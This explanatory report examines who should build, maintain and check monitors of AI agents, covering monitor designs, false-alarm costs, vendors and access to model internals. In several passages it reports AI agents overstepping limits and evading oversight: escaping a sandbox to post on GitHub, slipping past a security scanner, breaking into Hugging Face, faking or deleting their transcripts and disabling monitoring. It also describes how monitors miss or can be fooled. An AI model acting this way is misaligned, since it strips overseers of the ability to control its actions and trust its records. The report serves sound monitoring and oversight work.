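# Who should build and maintain the monitors that watch AI agents

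## What a monitor consists of and who can supply each part

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. At each step, the model reads the session so far and produces either text or a request to use a tool. Ordinary software carries out any request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Researchers call the full record of a session a trajectory, or a trace. It contains the instructions, the model's reasoning where that is visible, the actions and their results. A monitor is a separate system that reads a trajectory, or a single proposed action, and flags, blocks or escalates what looks harmful.

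Monitors exist because the companies that train AI models cannot yet guarantee how the models will behave. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that effective monitoring can reveal mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and the pursuit of a strategy that nobody approved. The monitor is now commonly a language model that reads the agent's actions, its reasoning or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

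An agent's developer is the organisation that trained its model, and its deployer is the organisation that puts it to work. OpenAI is both when its agents do research for its own staff, while a bank that rents a coding agent is only a deployer. A monitoring system has five parts (a log, a detector, a ruleset, human review and a response), and different organisations can supply them, so choosing who should build the monitor involves several decisions.

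### One action through the five parts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working monitor in enough detail to follow one command through it. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode, software, rather than the user, approves the agent's commands. In an example from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

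The rest of the system depends on the log, and in auto mode the detector gets only the part containing the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because an agent could write a persuasive excuse for a bad command, and it removes the tools' outputs because hostile instructions usually enter there. When Anthropic left the prose and outputs in, the detector did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When the detector got only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A drawback of the chosen version is that if the agent names a job the user never mentioned, the detector cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

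Most actions never reach the detector. File reads and searches are allowed because they are on a fixed list, and edits inside the project folder are allowed because the user can review them later. A command that deletes branches on a server does go to the detector, a language model that first outputs only yes or no on whether to block the command, with instructions to err towards blocking. If the output is yes, the model processes the same input again with step-by-step reasoning.

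The ruleset defines what the detector looks for. Anthropic supplies more than twenty default rules on what to block, some exceptions, and a slot where the customer describes which servers and services to trust. These sit inside a fixed template that sets out how to work out what a command actually does and what the user authorised. Under that template, a vague request to clean up does not authorise a mass deletion, so the detector would block the command.

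The next part is the response. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path, and the session continues. The software brings in a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, when it stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. Other systems involve people at different points. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers for the company's internal traffic, followed by human response.

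Each part of a monitor suits a different supplier. The log comes from whoever runs the software around the agent. Almost anyone can write a general rule against deleting shared data, but only the deployer knows which servers it trusts. Whoever handles the response must be able to stop a command before it runs, and a reviewer needs some idea of what normal work looks like in the deployer's organisation. When people talk about buying a monitor, they usually mean the detector.

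### Four kinds of detector

The oldest kind of monitor is a set of written rules that match the text of an action. These rules are fast, need little computing power, and can be checked by anyone who can read them. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) separates the threats that such rules can catch from those they cannot. Rules can catch a command to erase an entire disk, because it is dangerous wherever it appears. But a command that sends data to a web address may be routine reporting or theft, and the wording can be the same in both cases, so any pattern that blocks the theft also blocks the report. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud systems, overall accuracy on held-out test cases rose from 48% to 56%, but it did not change for threats to databases or to the software supply chain. Language models scored between 83.6% and 85.2% on the same cases. These results come from Yang's tests of a system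 Yang built, using curated cases rather than live traffic. The argument about identical wording holds regardless of the numbers, but it applies only to rules that have nothing but the wording to go on. A rule that can also look up whether the destination is public will distinguish more of these cases.

A guard model is a model trained to classify text or actions as safe or unsafe. In *SingGuard-NSFA*, the SingGuard Team at Ant Group (2026) released four with open weights, ranging from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They cover 185 kinds of risk. Each checks one message at a time, so they don't cover risks that only show up over a whole session. By the team's own count, they address 8 of the 17 agent threats listed by OWASP, a software-security organisation. Guard models detect what their categories describe, and the ones tested in *Towards a Unified Misuse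 Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) had no category for an agent that obeys an instruction planted in a web page or an email, an attack known as prompt injection.

A detector's performance can depend as much on what it assesses as on what it is made of. Pramod and colleagues compared monitors that assess the content of the conversation with monitors that assess the agent's actions. They scored each by the probability that it ranks a random harmful trace above a random harmless one. On prompt injection, the content monitors scored 0.52, barely better than chance, and the action monitors scored 0.99.

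The third option is a general model with instructions. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) defines such a monitor as a language model and a prompt. A deployer can therefore build one in an afternoon and change its policy by editing a paragraph. In the same work, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google performed about equally well as monitors with a variety of basic prompts, which suggests that a builder is not tied to one model company. These monitors share the general weaknesses of language models. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) lists invented findings and verdicts that change between runs, and adds that a reliable verdict may require a second agent with its own tools, at much higher cost. A model may also refuse the task. When Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, asked several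 models to label logs of agent misbehaviour, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have fixed this, but anyone who builds on another company's model is exposed to unexpected behaviour like this.

A probe is a small classifier trained to pick out a pattern in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. The watched model produces these numbers anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes trained on short texts failed on long ones until the team changed the design, which is worrying for agents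 because their sessions run long. The tests also covered users' requests, not agents' actions. A probe needs access to the model's internals, so the developer is the natural builder, but outside companies build them too. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect when a model is cheating on its task.

Builders often combine different kinds of monitor, mostly to save money. Kramár and colleagues use the probe's result for clear cases and send only the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars are wide. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) similarly uses written rules to select which actions a language model examines.

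### Before the harm or after it

A monitor can work in real time, examining an action before it runs, or after the fact, reading the stored log. Pramod and colleagues show that a real-time monitor can have little time to block harm. In one of their traces, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and mails the stolen data out at message 68. A flag at message 1 would be too early, because the agent has done nothing wrong, and a flag at message 71 would be too late, because the data is gone. A flag is useful between the first harmful commitment and the final act. The median length of this window was 10 messages for harmful tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking pieces, and 2 messages for prompt injection. On the split-up tasks, every monitor they tested was poor at raising its first flag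 within the window, including monitors that scored well when a flag counted regardless of when it came.

Speed therefore matters especially in real-time monitoring. The SingGuard models have a fast mode that answers in about 50 milliseconds and a slower one that writes out its reasoning for later audits. A reviewer working after the session can read all of it and apply rules that did not exist when the agent acted. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) proposes summarizing each trajectory once and checking the summary against new policies as they arrive, without rereading the original.

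Thorough review is still expensive. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated. Hall and Thompson recount that it had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to do most of the reading. The review could not undo the break-in, but METR could do it as an outsider with access to the records. A monitor that blocks actions has to run inside the deployer's systems, where its errors stop people's work.

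### What false alarms cost

A monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Moving the threshold for a flag raises or lowers both rates together. How many alerts are real depends on both rates and on how rare harm is.

In a hypothetical example, a deployer's agents produce 10 million trajectories, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor detects 93% of the harmful trajectories and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

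| Illustration | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

The monitor raises 93 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 1,076 is real. If a person needs five minutes for each alert, reviewing them all takes about 8,300 hours, which is about a year's work for five people, or 90 hours for every harmful case found. A perfect detection rate would add only seven cases, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would save 7,500 hours. For a deployer with few reviewers, reducing false alarms is probably more useful, unless one of the seven missed cases is a disaster.

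The false-alarm rates in many published results look worse at this scale. Pramod and colleagues report detection while allowing false alarms on up to 10% of harmless traces, which would mean a million false alerts here. Hall and Thompson found that the best AI auditors caught nearly all cheating on tasks, and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would mean half a million. They conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but do not look feasible where someone must catch nearly every case.

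Having software check flagged actions a second time reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's tests, the quick first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the reasoning stage brought that down to 0.4%. The share of dangerous overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, on a sample of only 52. These rates are per action. If a harmless session has 50 checked actions and the errors are independent, a rate of 0.4% would produce at least one false block in about 18% of such sessions. Anthropic can tolerate this because the agent needs only one retry after a false block. The same detector might be unusable if a person had to review every block.

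People can also be unreliable reviewers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed an agent's commands one by one, and Anthropic secretly swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, against 89% for the automated monitor. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so an engineer guarding a live database would presumably do better. The decline over a session is harder to explain by these limitations, and it fits the company's finding that ordinary users approve 97% of such requests. A monitor that sends people thousands of false alerts also tires the people meant to catch its mistakes.

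### Four jobs and three suppliers

The question of who should build a monitor covers four separate jobs. Building means designing the detector and writing the first ruleset. Maintaining means updating both, since detectors lose accuracy as agents and attacks change. Running means feeding in the agent's log every day, setting the threshold and staffing the review queue. Checking means testing whether the monitor works, for instance by planting harmful cases and counting how many it flags.

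Different parties can supply different parts of a monitor, as auto mode shows. Anthropic builds and maintains the detector. Customers describe their own trusted systems and add rules, and their administrators can switch auto mode off. For part of the checking, Anthropic brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which attacked the monitor for two weeks and then tested the repaired version on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer and check monitors on an ongoing basis. They would assess, among other things, whether monitors cover every place where agents run, whether they would detect an agent that went rogue, and whether there are grounds to trust them. The threshold is hard to hand to an outsider because it depends on how many alerts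 the deployer's own staff can read.

Monitors come from three kinds of supplier. An organisation builds and maintains an in-house monitor to watch its own agents. Another company builds and maintains a vendor-supplied monitor, then sells or licenses it to the user. Anyone may inspect, run and change an open-source monitor's code, rules or model weights, though projects differ in which of these they open. The same monitor can be in-house or vendor-supplied, depending on whose agents it watches. Auto mode, for example, is in-house when it watches the agents of Anthropic's own engineers and vendor-supplied when it watches a customer's. An organisation could also combine these sources, for example by applying its own rules to an open guard model and having an outside firm test it once a year.

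### Three older fields

Antivirus software looks for malicious programs on a computer. The first scanners compared files with signatures, which are short sequences of code taken from known malware. Later ones also watch how programs behave. Specialist companies supply many scanners and update them frequently. Makers of operating systems include their own, and there are a few open-source scanners. As with agents, harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones, and attackers change their methods once a detector recognises them.

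Network intrusion detection examines the traffic on an organisation's network for signs of attack. Different parties often supply the parts of a monitor in this field. A company may run an open-source detection engine, subscribe to a vendor's ruleset and have its own analysts write further rules specific to its machines. Those analysts also read the alerts, and they have struggled with false alarms for decades, for the reason shown in the illustration above. Of the three fields, this is the closest model for dividing the work of monitoring agents.

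Content moderation detects posts, images and videos that break the law or a platform's rules. Large platforms mostly build their own classifiers and employ or contract people to decide difficult cases. Smaller platforms buy tools, and companies share databases of digital fingerprints of known illegal images. Content moderation resembles agent monitoring in two ways. Judgments depend on context, since the same video can be propaganda in one post and news reporting in another, and platforms police activity that they earn money from.

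Agent monitors differ from antivirus software in two ways. A scanner can simply delete malware because all of it is unwanted, but an agent does useful work nearly all the time, and a harmful command may come from an honest attempt to help, as with the deleted branches. The larger difference is that virus writers don't also make the scanners, whereas the same company often makes both the agent and its monitor. monika_j and Hobbhahn observe that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and in Anthropic's first account of auto mode, one Claude model checked another's commands. METR's investigators, who used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents, found that it would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" under review. That is one team's experience with one model, and a model from another company might have done the same. Hall and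 Thompson have begun to study whether models judge others from the same company more leniently, but they have not yet published an answer.

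## The three kinds of supplier and what they offer in 2026

Whether a monitor is in-house or vendor-supplied depends on whose agents it watches and who maintains it. Who maintains it matters more here than who built it, because the maintainer's changes determine what the monitor will catch.

The labels can overlap because a monitor can be open-source regardless of who maintains it. If a bank takes a free open-source monitor and does its own repairs, that monitor is both open-source and in-house. A company can also sell one monitor and give another away.

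### OpenAI's monitor of its own agents

OpenAI described its in-house monitor several times during 2026, and outsiders examined it, so its development is unusually easy to follow. In March the company reported that it was using GPT-5.4 Thinking to review the coding agents its staff use. The monitor read everything the agents saw and did, including their reasoning. OpenAI said it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with the rest coming mostly from custom or local setups. The more serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes.

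By then the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. That is at most one alert per 10,000 trajectories, few enough for a small team to read properly. The number of alerts is weak evidence of the detection rate, which depends on what the monitor missed. OpenAI noted that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported on their own, and more, but employees report only what they notice. The monitor found agents disguising commands, calling copies of themselves to get around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not detected any sabotage or scheming.

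Two outside researchers, one each from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, later estimated the coverage. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how they worked inside OpenAI for three weeks from 21 July, with access to its code, internal documentation and the monitor's prompts. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports their estimate that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For all agentic traffic from OpenAI's strongest models, the estimate was 75% to 94%.

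When a session grows too long for the model, the software condenses the earlier part, and the monitor skipped those events. Constantin reports that this left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unwatched from May to July. Together, the two Codex figures imply that the monitor read roughly 89% of internal Codex traffic in those months. OpenAI's staff found the fault before the visitors arrived and fixed it during the visit.

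The March figure may still have been right, since it was for an earlier period and OpenAI may have counted traffic differently. But a coverage figure depends heavily on what the total includes. When the outside review began, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Such a gap, however large, does not affect a percentage of coding traffic.

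OpenAI changed what the monitor judges after trouble with one model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Staff asked it to improve a public benchmark and post the results only on Slack, the company's chat system. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it got past a security scanner by taking steps that could each look acceptable alone.

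OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that assesses the whole trajectory. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the work continue. OpenAI tested the monitor, along with changes to the model's training, by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI gave no detection rates. The test also used failures the company already knew about, so the result is better evidence that OpenAI fixed those failures than that the monitor will catch new ones.

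The break-in at Hugging Face led to a larger expansion of OpenAI's monitoring. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would do more monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work. This takes 20% more computing during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. By the end of October, the monitoring covered training, evaluations, internal use and some external deployments, according to webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that month that its agents had disabled parts of the monitoring system, according to Rao's *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (2026).

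The monitor that OpenAI described in late October has more parts than the one it described in March. It starts with probes on the model's activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally people. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic for things the monitor should have caught.

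OpenAI also gave its staff and software more power to stop agents. Its November paper, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Research models train without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. If someone orders a halt, the model's output stops within 35 seconds. An agent could delete many files in that time, so this control can limit an incident but cannot replace a check that runs before each action.

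By December OpenAI was also using the monitor to measure how well its models behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists internal deployment monitoring as one of its methods, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. A monitor that misses a tenth of the traffic can still catch many incidents, but it will give a misleading estimate of how often models misbehave if the missed tenth is mostly very long sessions.

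### Monitors that come with the agent

Claude Code's auto mode is the clearest case of a developer selling an agent and its monitor together. Anthropic turned it on by default in 2026, so customers get a monitor without having to set one up. Codex has a similar feature called auto-review. Since many customers keep the default settings, these bundled monitors probably watch more agents outside the AI companies than any separately sold product does.

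A customer can use a bundled monitor without a separate installation or contract, and the developer can place it directly between the agent's request and the tool. But the monitor covers only that developer's agent, so a firm whose engineers use both Claude Code and Codex has two monitors, with different rules and different criteria for what a user has authorised. Its security staff must write their list of trusted servers twice and keep both copies current.

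Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 for monitoring and containing increasingly capable agents. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* reports that the company had already studied coding agents' behavior across a million tasks and used the results to build real-time monitoring for its agent Gemini Spark.

### Watcher, a monitor from an outside vendor

Apollo Research, which ran test attacks on auto mode for Anthropic, sells a monitor called Watcher. Its main selling point is that one set of rules can cover agents from several developers. According to Apollo Research's *Watcher*, auto mode and auto-review suit a single developer with a single agent, while security teams need central rules and a view of every session. This description comes from a competitor and understates what administrators can already control in auto mode. Apollo also says it is working with the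 companies behind both features so that Watcher fits with them.

An administrator installs Watcher by sending a command to engineers' machines through the company's device-management system. The installer adds hooks to the coding agent, which are points where the agent's software runs another program before continuing. Watcher's hooks run when a session starts or ends, when the user types a request, and when the agent asks to use a tool or needs permission. Support for a new agent therefore depends on whether its developer provides hooks. Watcher began with Claude Code and Codex, and Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* now also lists Copilot CLI, from Microsoft's GitHub.

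Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a system that checks each proposed action in up to three stages. Written rules settle 55% of the actions in Apollo's own traffic, for example by approving anything that only reads a file. A small, cheap model (by default OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna) checks the rest and sends about 6% of all actions to a stronger model (by default Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7), which makes the final decision.

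The models score each action from 1 to 10 for severity, which Apollo defines as the loss of control that the action would cause or reveal. Including what an action reveals lets the monitor stop an action that does no damage itself. For example, if a malicious web page has taken over an agent and the agent asks to read a file of passwords, nothing has leaked yet, but the agent's next step will probably leak the passwords.

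Customers can set the score at which Watcher blocks an agent's action, but it never blocks scores of 1 to 3 and always blocks 9 and 10. For example, installing a package that isn't on the company's approved list scores 4 in Apollo's guide. The default threshold of 6 allows this, but a bank might lower the threshold to block it. Overwriting the main copy of a team's code scores 7, so the default threshold blocks it.

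Watcher reads most of the session but usually leaves out the results that tools return, because they make up most of the text. Removing them reduced accuracy slightly and saved a lot of money. Apollo found that removing the agent's own messages made the monitor worse. Anthropic removes both before auto mode's detector reads the session, partly because an agent can persuade a monitor. Each company tested on its own cases, and Apollo's are largely failures that it inserted into ordinary sessions. Agents that argue for their own bad commands might be rarer in Apollo's cases than in Anthropic's.

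A second set of monitors runs in the background and reads longer stretches of each session to find patterns that appear only across several actions, such as an agent drifting from its task. These monitors can use slower, stronger models because nobody is waiting for an answer. When a monitor's score is high enough, Watcher can insert a suggestion into the text the agent reads next. Apollo says agents generally follow these suggestions, though less reliably once they have committed to a wrong approach.

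Apollo reports that Watcher catches 93% of high-severity failures, raises false alarms on under 1% of harmless tool calls, and adds 3% to 5% to the cost of running the agent. The default setting also makes sessions 6% to 8% slower. A cheaper setting catches 88.4% of high-severity failures and adds 1% to 3% to the cost.

These results come from Apollo Research's tests of its own product, and its method probably makes the product look better than it is. The test set holds 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions. A research scientist scored more than 100 of the inserted failures by hand, and Apollo then used strong language models to label thousands more in the same way. It chose Watcher's models and thresholds by how well they did on its evaluations, so the 93% partly reflects tuning to the test. The 93% also covers only scores of 8 to 10, and the false-alarm rate covers only scores of 1 to 3. Neither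 includes the cases in between, where people would disagree most about whether to block.

The figure from everyday use may be more informative for a buyer. Watcher blocks fewer than one action in a thousand in daily traffic. If blocks are independent, fewer than one in twenty sessions of 50 actions will include a block. Engineers will tolerate that, but nobody knows how many harmful actions Watcher let through in the same traffic.

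Apollo can host session records and grading on its servers, or the customer can run everything on its own machines. Apollo and the customer both shape the ruleset. Apollo supplies about 60 built-in rules and can update its default settings, while administrators can add rules, lock settings and rewrite the prompts that the grading models receive.

Apollo, which makes Watcher, will also help check other people's monitors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo as one of four outside groups that will evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The others are METR, the research group Transluce, and Goodfire, which builds probes for catching cheating models. The programme will need its rules on disclosing conflicts of interest, because two of the four groups make monitoring tools themselves.

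Start-ups in this market often get acquired. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, SentinelOne agreed to buy Prompt Security, and F5 bought CalypsoAI. All four buyers were established network or security companies, and the start-ups mostly sold filters for attacks and data leaks in AI applications. Snyk, which sells security tools to programmers, bought Invariant Labs, whose work was closer to agent monitoring. Some deployers will therefore get a monitor as an add-on to a security contract they already have. That makes buying easier, but they may end up with a monitor they never compared with any other.

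### What "open" covers

Companies use "open-source" for quite different releases. Open code lets a deployer see what the software records, fix it and connect it to a new agent. Open rules let anyone read and change what the monitor treats as harmful. Open weights let a deployer run a guard model on its own machines and retrain it, but reading the weights doesn't show why the model flagged one action and allowed another. Open test data lets an outsider repeat the maker's measurements. A release can include any of these without the others.

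Four releases show the spread:

| Release | Code | Rules | Weights | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | Examples for running it | Harm categories, which users can edit in the prompt | Open, with licence conditions | Not released |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Examples for running it | Published harm categories | Open | Partly released |
| AgentDoG (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | Open | Published risk categories | Open | Released |
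| AgentMon Live (Codenotary) | Open | Checks are in the code | None announced | None announced |

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023, before coding agents were common, to classify users' requests to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers. Its list of harms is in the prompt, so a deployer can add or delete a category without retraining the model. Under its licence, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for permission to use it. This affects only a handful of firms, but they include some of the largest deployers of agents.

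Qwen3Guard, from 2025, does a similar job in many more languages. It adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, which strict and lenient deployers can treat differently. One version checks a reply while the model is still writing it. Both families started out checking conversations, and guard models of that kind do much worse on agents' actions than on text.

AgentDoG, from early 2026, is a guard model for trajectories. It can label where a risk came from, how the agent went wrong and what harm could follow, as well as give a verdict. The labels can help a reviewer decide whom to call, since an instruction hidden in a web page and a badly worded request from a colleague need different responses. Its models have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so a deployer can run them on modest hardware. The laboratory also published its test trajectories, so other builders can compare their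 monitors on the same cases.

AgentMon Live supplies a different part of a monitoring system, mainly the log. Codenotary, a software company in Houston, released it for Claude Code in November 2026 and added support for Codex and Amazon's agent Kiro within about a week. It either reads the session files that Codex leaves on the machine or runs beside the agent as a plugin, and it shows commands, file changes and network connections in the order they happened. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Codenotary expands AgentMon Live to track AI coders* that it also flags failed tests, unfinished work and unsupported claims of success.

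Those checks are useful, but they mostly catch poor work. A deployer worried about stolen data would also need a detector, perhaps one of the guard models above, and something to block the action. The software is free under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone change it and sell the result. Hall (2026), in *AgentMon Live Widens Its Watch to Codex and Kiro*, points out that users can read the source before they try it, and discloses that Codenotary sponsors the site that published the article. Codenotary also has other products, so the tool's future depends for now on one company's plans, although anyone could continue developing the published code.

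### Cases on the border

For a customer, auto mode and Watcher are both vendor-supplied, but Anthropic also makes the agent that auto mode watches, while Apollo doesn't make Claude Code or Codex. The term "vendor-supplied" hides this difference, which affects what the supplier can see and what it might prefer not to find. It therefore helps to ask whether a monitor's vendor also developed the agent.

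OpenAI's monitoring of external deployments is closest to vendor-supplied, though the label fits badly. The monitor isn't in-house for the customer, who owns the agents, because OpenAI maintains the detector and decides what counts as harmful. But the customer hasn't bought a monitor either, since OpenAI runs it as its own safeguard. A customer who relies on it is in a weaker position than one who buys Watcher. The customer may not be able to set the threshold, add rules or see the alerts, and OpenAI's definition of harm may omit things that matter to the customer, such as an agent that quietly breaks the company's billing system.

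Deployers can also use an open-weight guard model as a paid service. Several cloud companies host Llama Guard and charge for each request. This service is vendor-supplied, since the host chooses the version, keeps it running and receives the deployer's text on its servers. The open weights still let the deployer download the same model, run its own copy and the hosted one on the same cases, and see whether the answers match, which it couldn't do with a closed service. If the host changes the version or closes down, the deployer can also move to another host and keep the same detector.

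The most common borderline case is probably an in-house monitor that calls another company's model. Suppose the bank from the opening example writes its own prompt, sets its own threshold and sends each trajectory to a Claude model for a verdict. The monitor is in-house because the bank decides what to flag and can change it the same day. But Anthropic controls the model and decides when to retire it. The replacement may score the same trajectory differently, so the bank has to retest its monitor on a schedule it didn't choose. The bank could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, if there is one good enough to monitor its agents.

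Apollo's Watcher also depends on outside model companies, because by default its judgments come from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Even a customer that runs Watcher on its own machines sends material to those companies, unless it arranges to use its own models. Apollo argues that Watcher can avoid the biases a monitor shares with an agent from the same company, because customers can mix models. The default setup avoids these biases only in part. A GPT model decides which actions reach the last stage, where a Claude model makes the final decision, so Codex and Claude Code are each still judged at one stage by a model from the company that made them. A customer that buys Watcher for a second opinion should therefore check which models it uses, and change them if necessary.

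## Access: what the builder of a monitor can see and know

The main argument for building a monitor in-house is about information. Set out as premises, it is:

1. A monitor works better when it has more information.
2. The most useful information is the agent's full reasoning, the model's internal signals, the organisation's own policies and a sense of what normal work looks like there.
3. The developer or the deployer holds this information.
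4. So the developer or the deployer should build the monitor.

The argument also assumes that giving the information to an outside builder is harder than building a good monitor in-house. Whether it is depends on the information. A bank can describe its trusted servers to a vendor in a page of text, but it can't pass on the activations of the Claude model it rents, because it never receives them.

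### Who holds what

The phrase "the developer or the deployer" covers two organisations that usually know different things.

| Information | Who starts with it | How someone else could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and tool results | The deployer, and the developer if it hosts the agent | Hooks or log files |
| Full written reasoning | The developer, which may show customers only a summary | The developer releases it |
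| Activations | Whoever runs the model | Open weights, or a deal with the developer |
| Local policy and trusted systems | The deployer | A written description |
| What is normal there | The deployer | Months of logs, or staff who know the work |
| Attacks on other organisations | Vendors and developers with many customers | A subscription or shared reports |

OpenAI has nearly everything in the table when it watches its own staff's agents, so the argument fits OpenAI well, but it fits the bank much less. If the bank builds its own monitor, it can use its policies and its knowledge of normal work, but it has no activations and may not have the full reasoning. If it relies on the developer's monitor, that monitor can use the model's internals but lacks the bank's policies and knowledge of normal work, which is why auto mode has a slot where customers describe their systems. A vendor or an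 open-source project starts with neither the developer's access nor the bank's knowledge, though a vendor's hooks can supply the agent's actions.

### Whether more information helps

More information doesn't always improve a monitor. Text written by the agent is evidence of what the agent is doing, but the agent can also use it to persuade the monitor that nothing is wrong. Tests by Anthropic and Apollo suggest that such text can help one monitor and hurt another.

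Agents can also tamper with the record. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reviews METR's findings on the July break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated had been successfully faked in places. These fakes were all small in scale, but METR could not rule out having missed better ones.

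The developer's access to full reasoning may also become less valuable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that make written reasoning less useful to a monitor: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning shows. Better pretraining and some changes to model design strengthened the first, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could strengthen the second. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

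Activations can contain information that the model never writes down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate activations into English. The method starts with two copies of the model under study and trains one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards an accurate rebuild, so the description has to carry information about the original activation.

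Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. A monitor that reads only text would have no direct evidence of such a belief. Nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being true, so the team checked its cases with other methods. The audit is the best support for the premise that inside information helps, and it relied on information that a deployer renting the model doesn't have.

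### How a probe works and why it needs the weights

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, which is the activation. To build a probe, someone first collects texts and labels them harmful or harmless. They run each text through the model and save the activations from a chosen layer. They then train a small classifier on the saved numbers. The simplest kind computes

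score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, sums the results and adds b. Then σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until harmful examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. The builder must then decide how to combine the scores of many tokens and where to set the threshold. A plain average is risky for monitoring agents, because one harmful command hardly changes the average over a long session.

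Running the probe takes very little computing. If h has 8,000 numbers and the model uses 30 billion parameters for each token, the probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per token and the model needs about 30 billion, nearly four million times as many. By contrast, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that a language-model monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of running that model.

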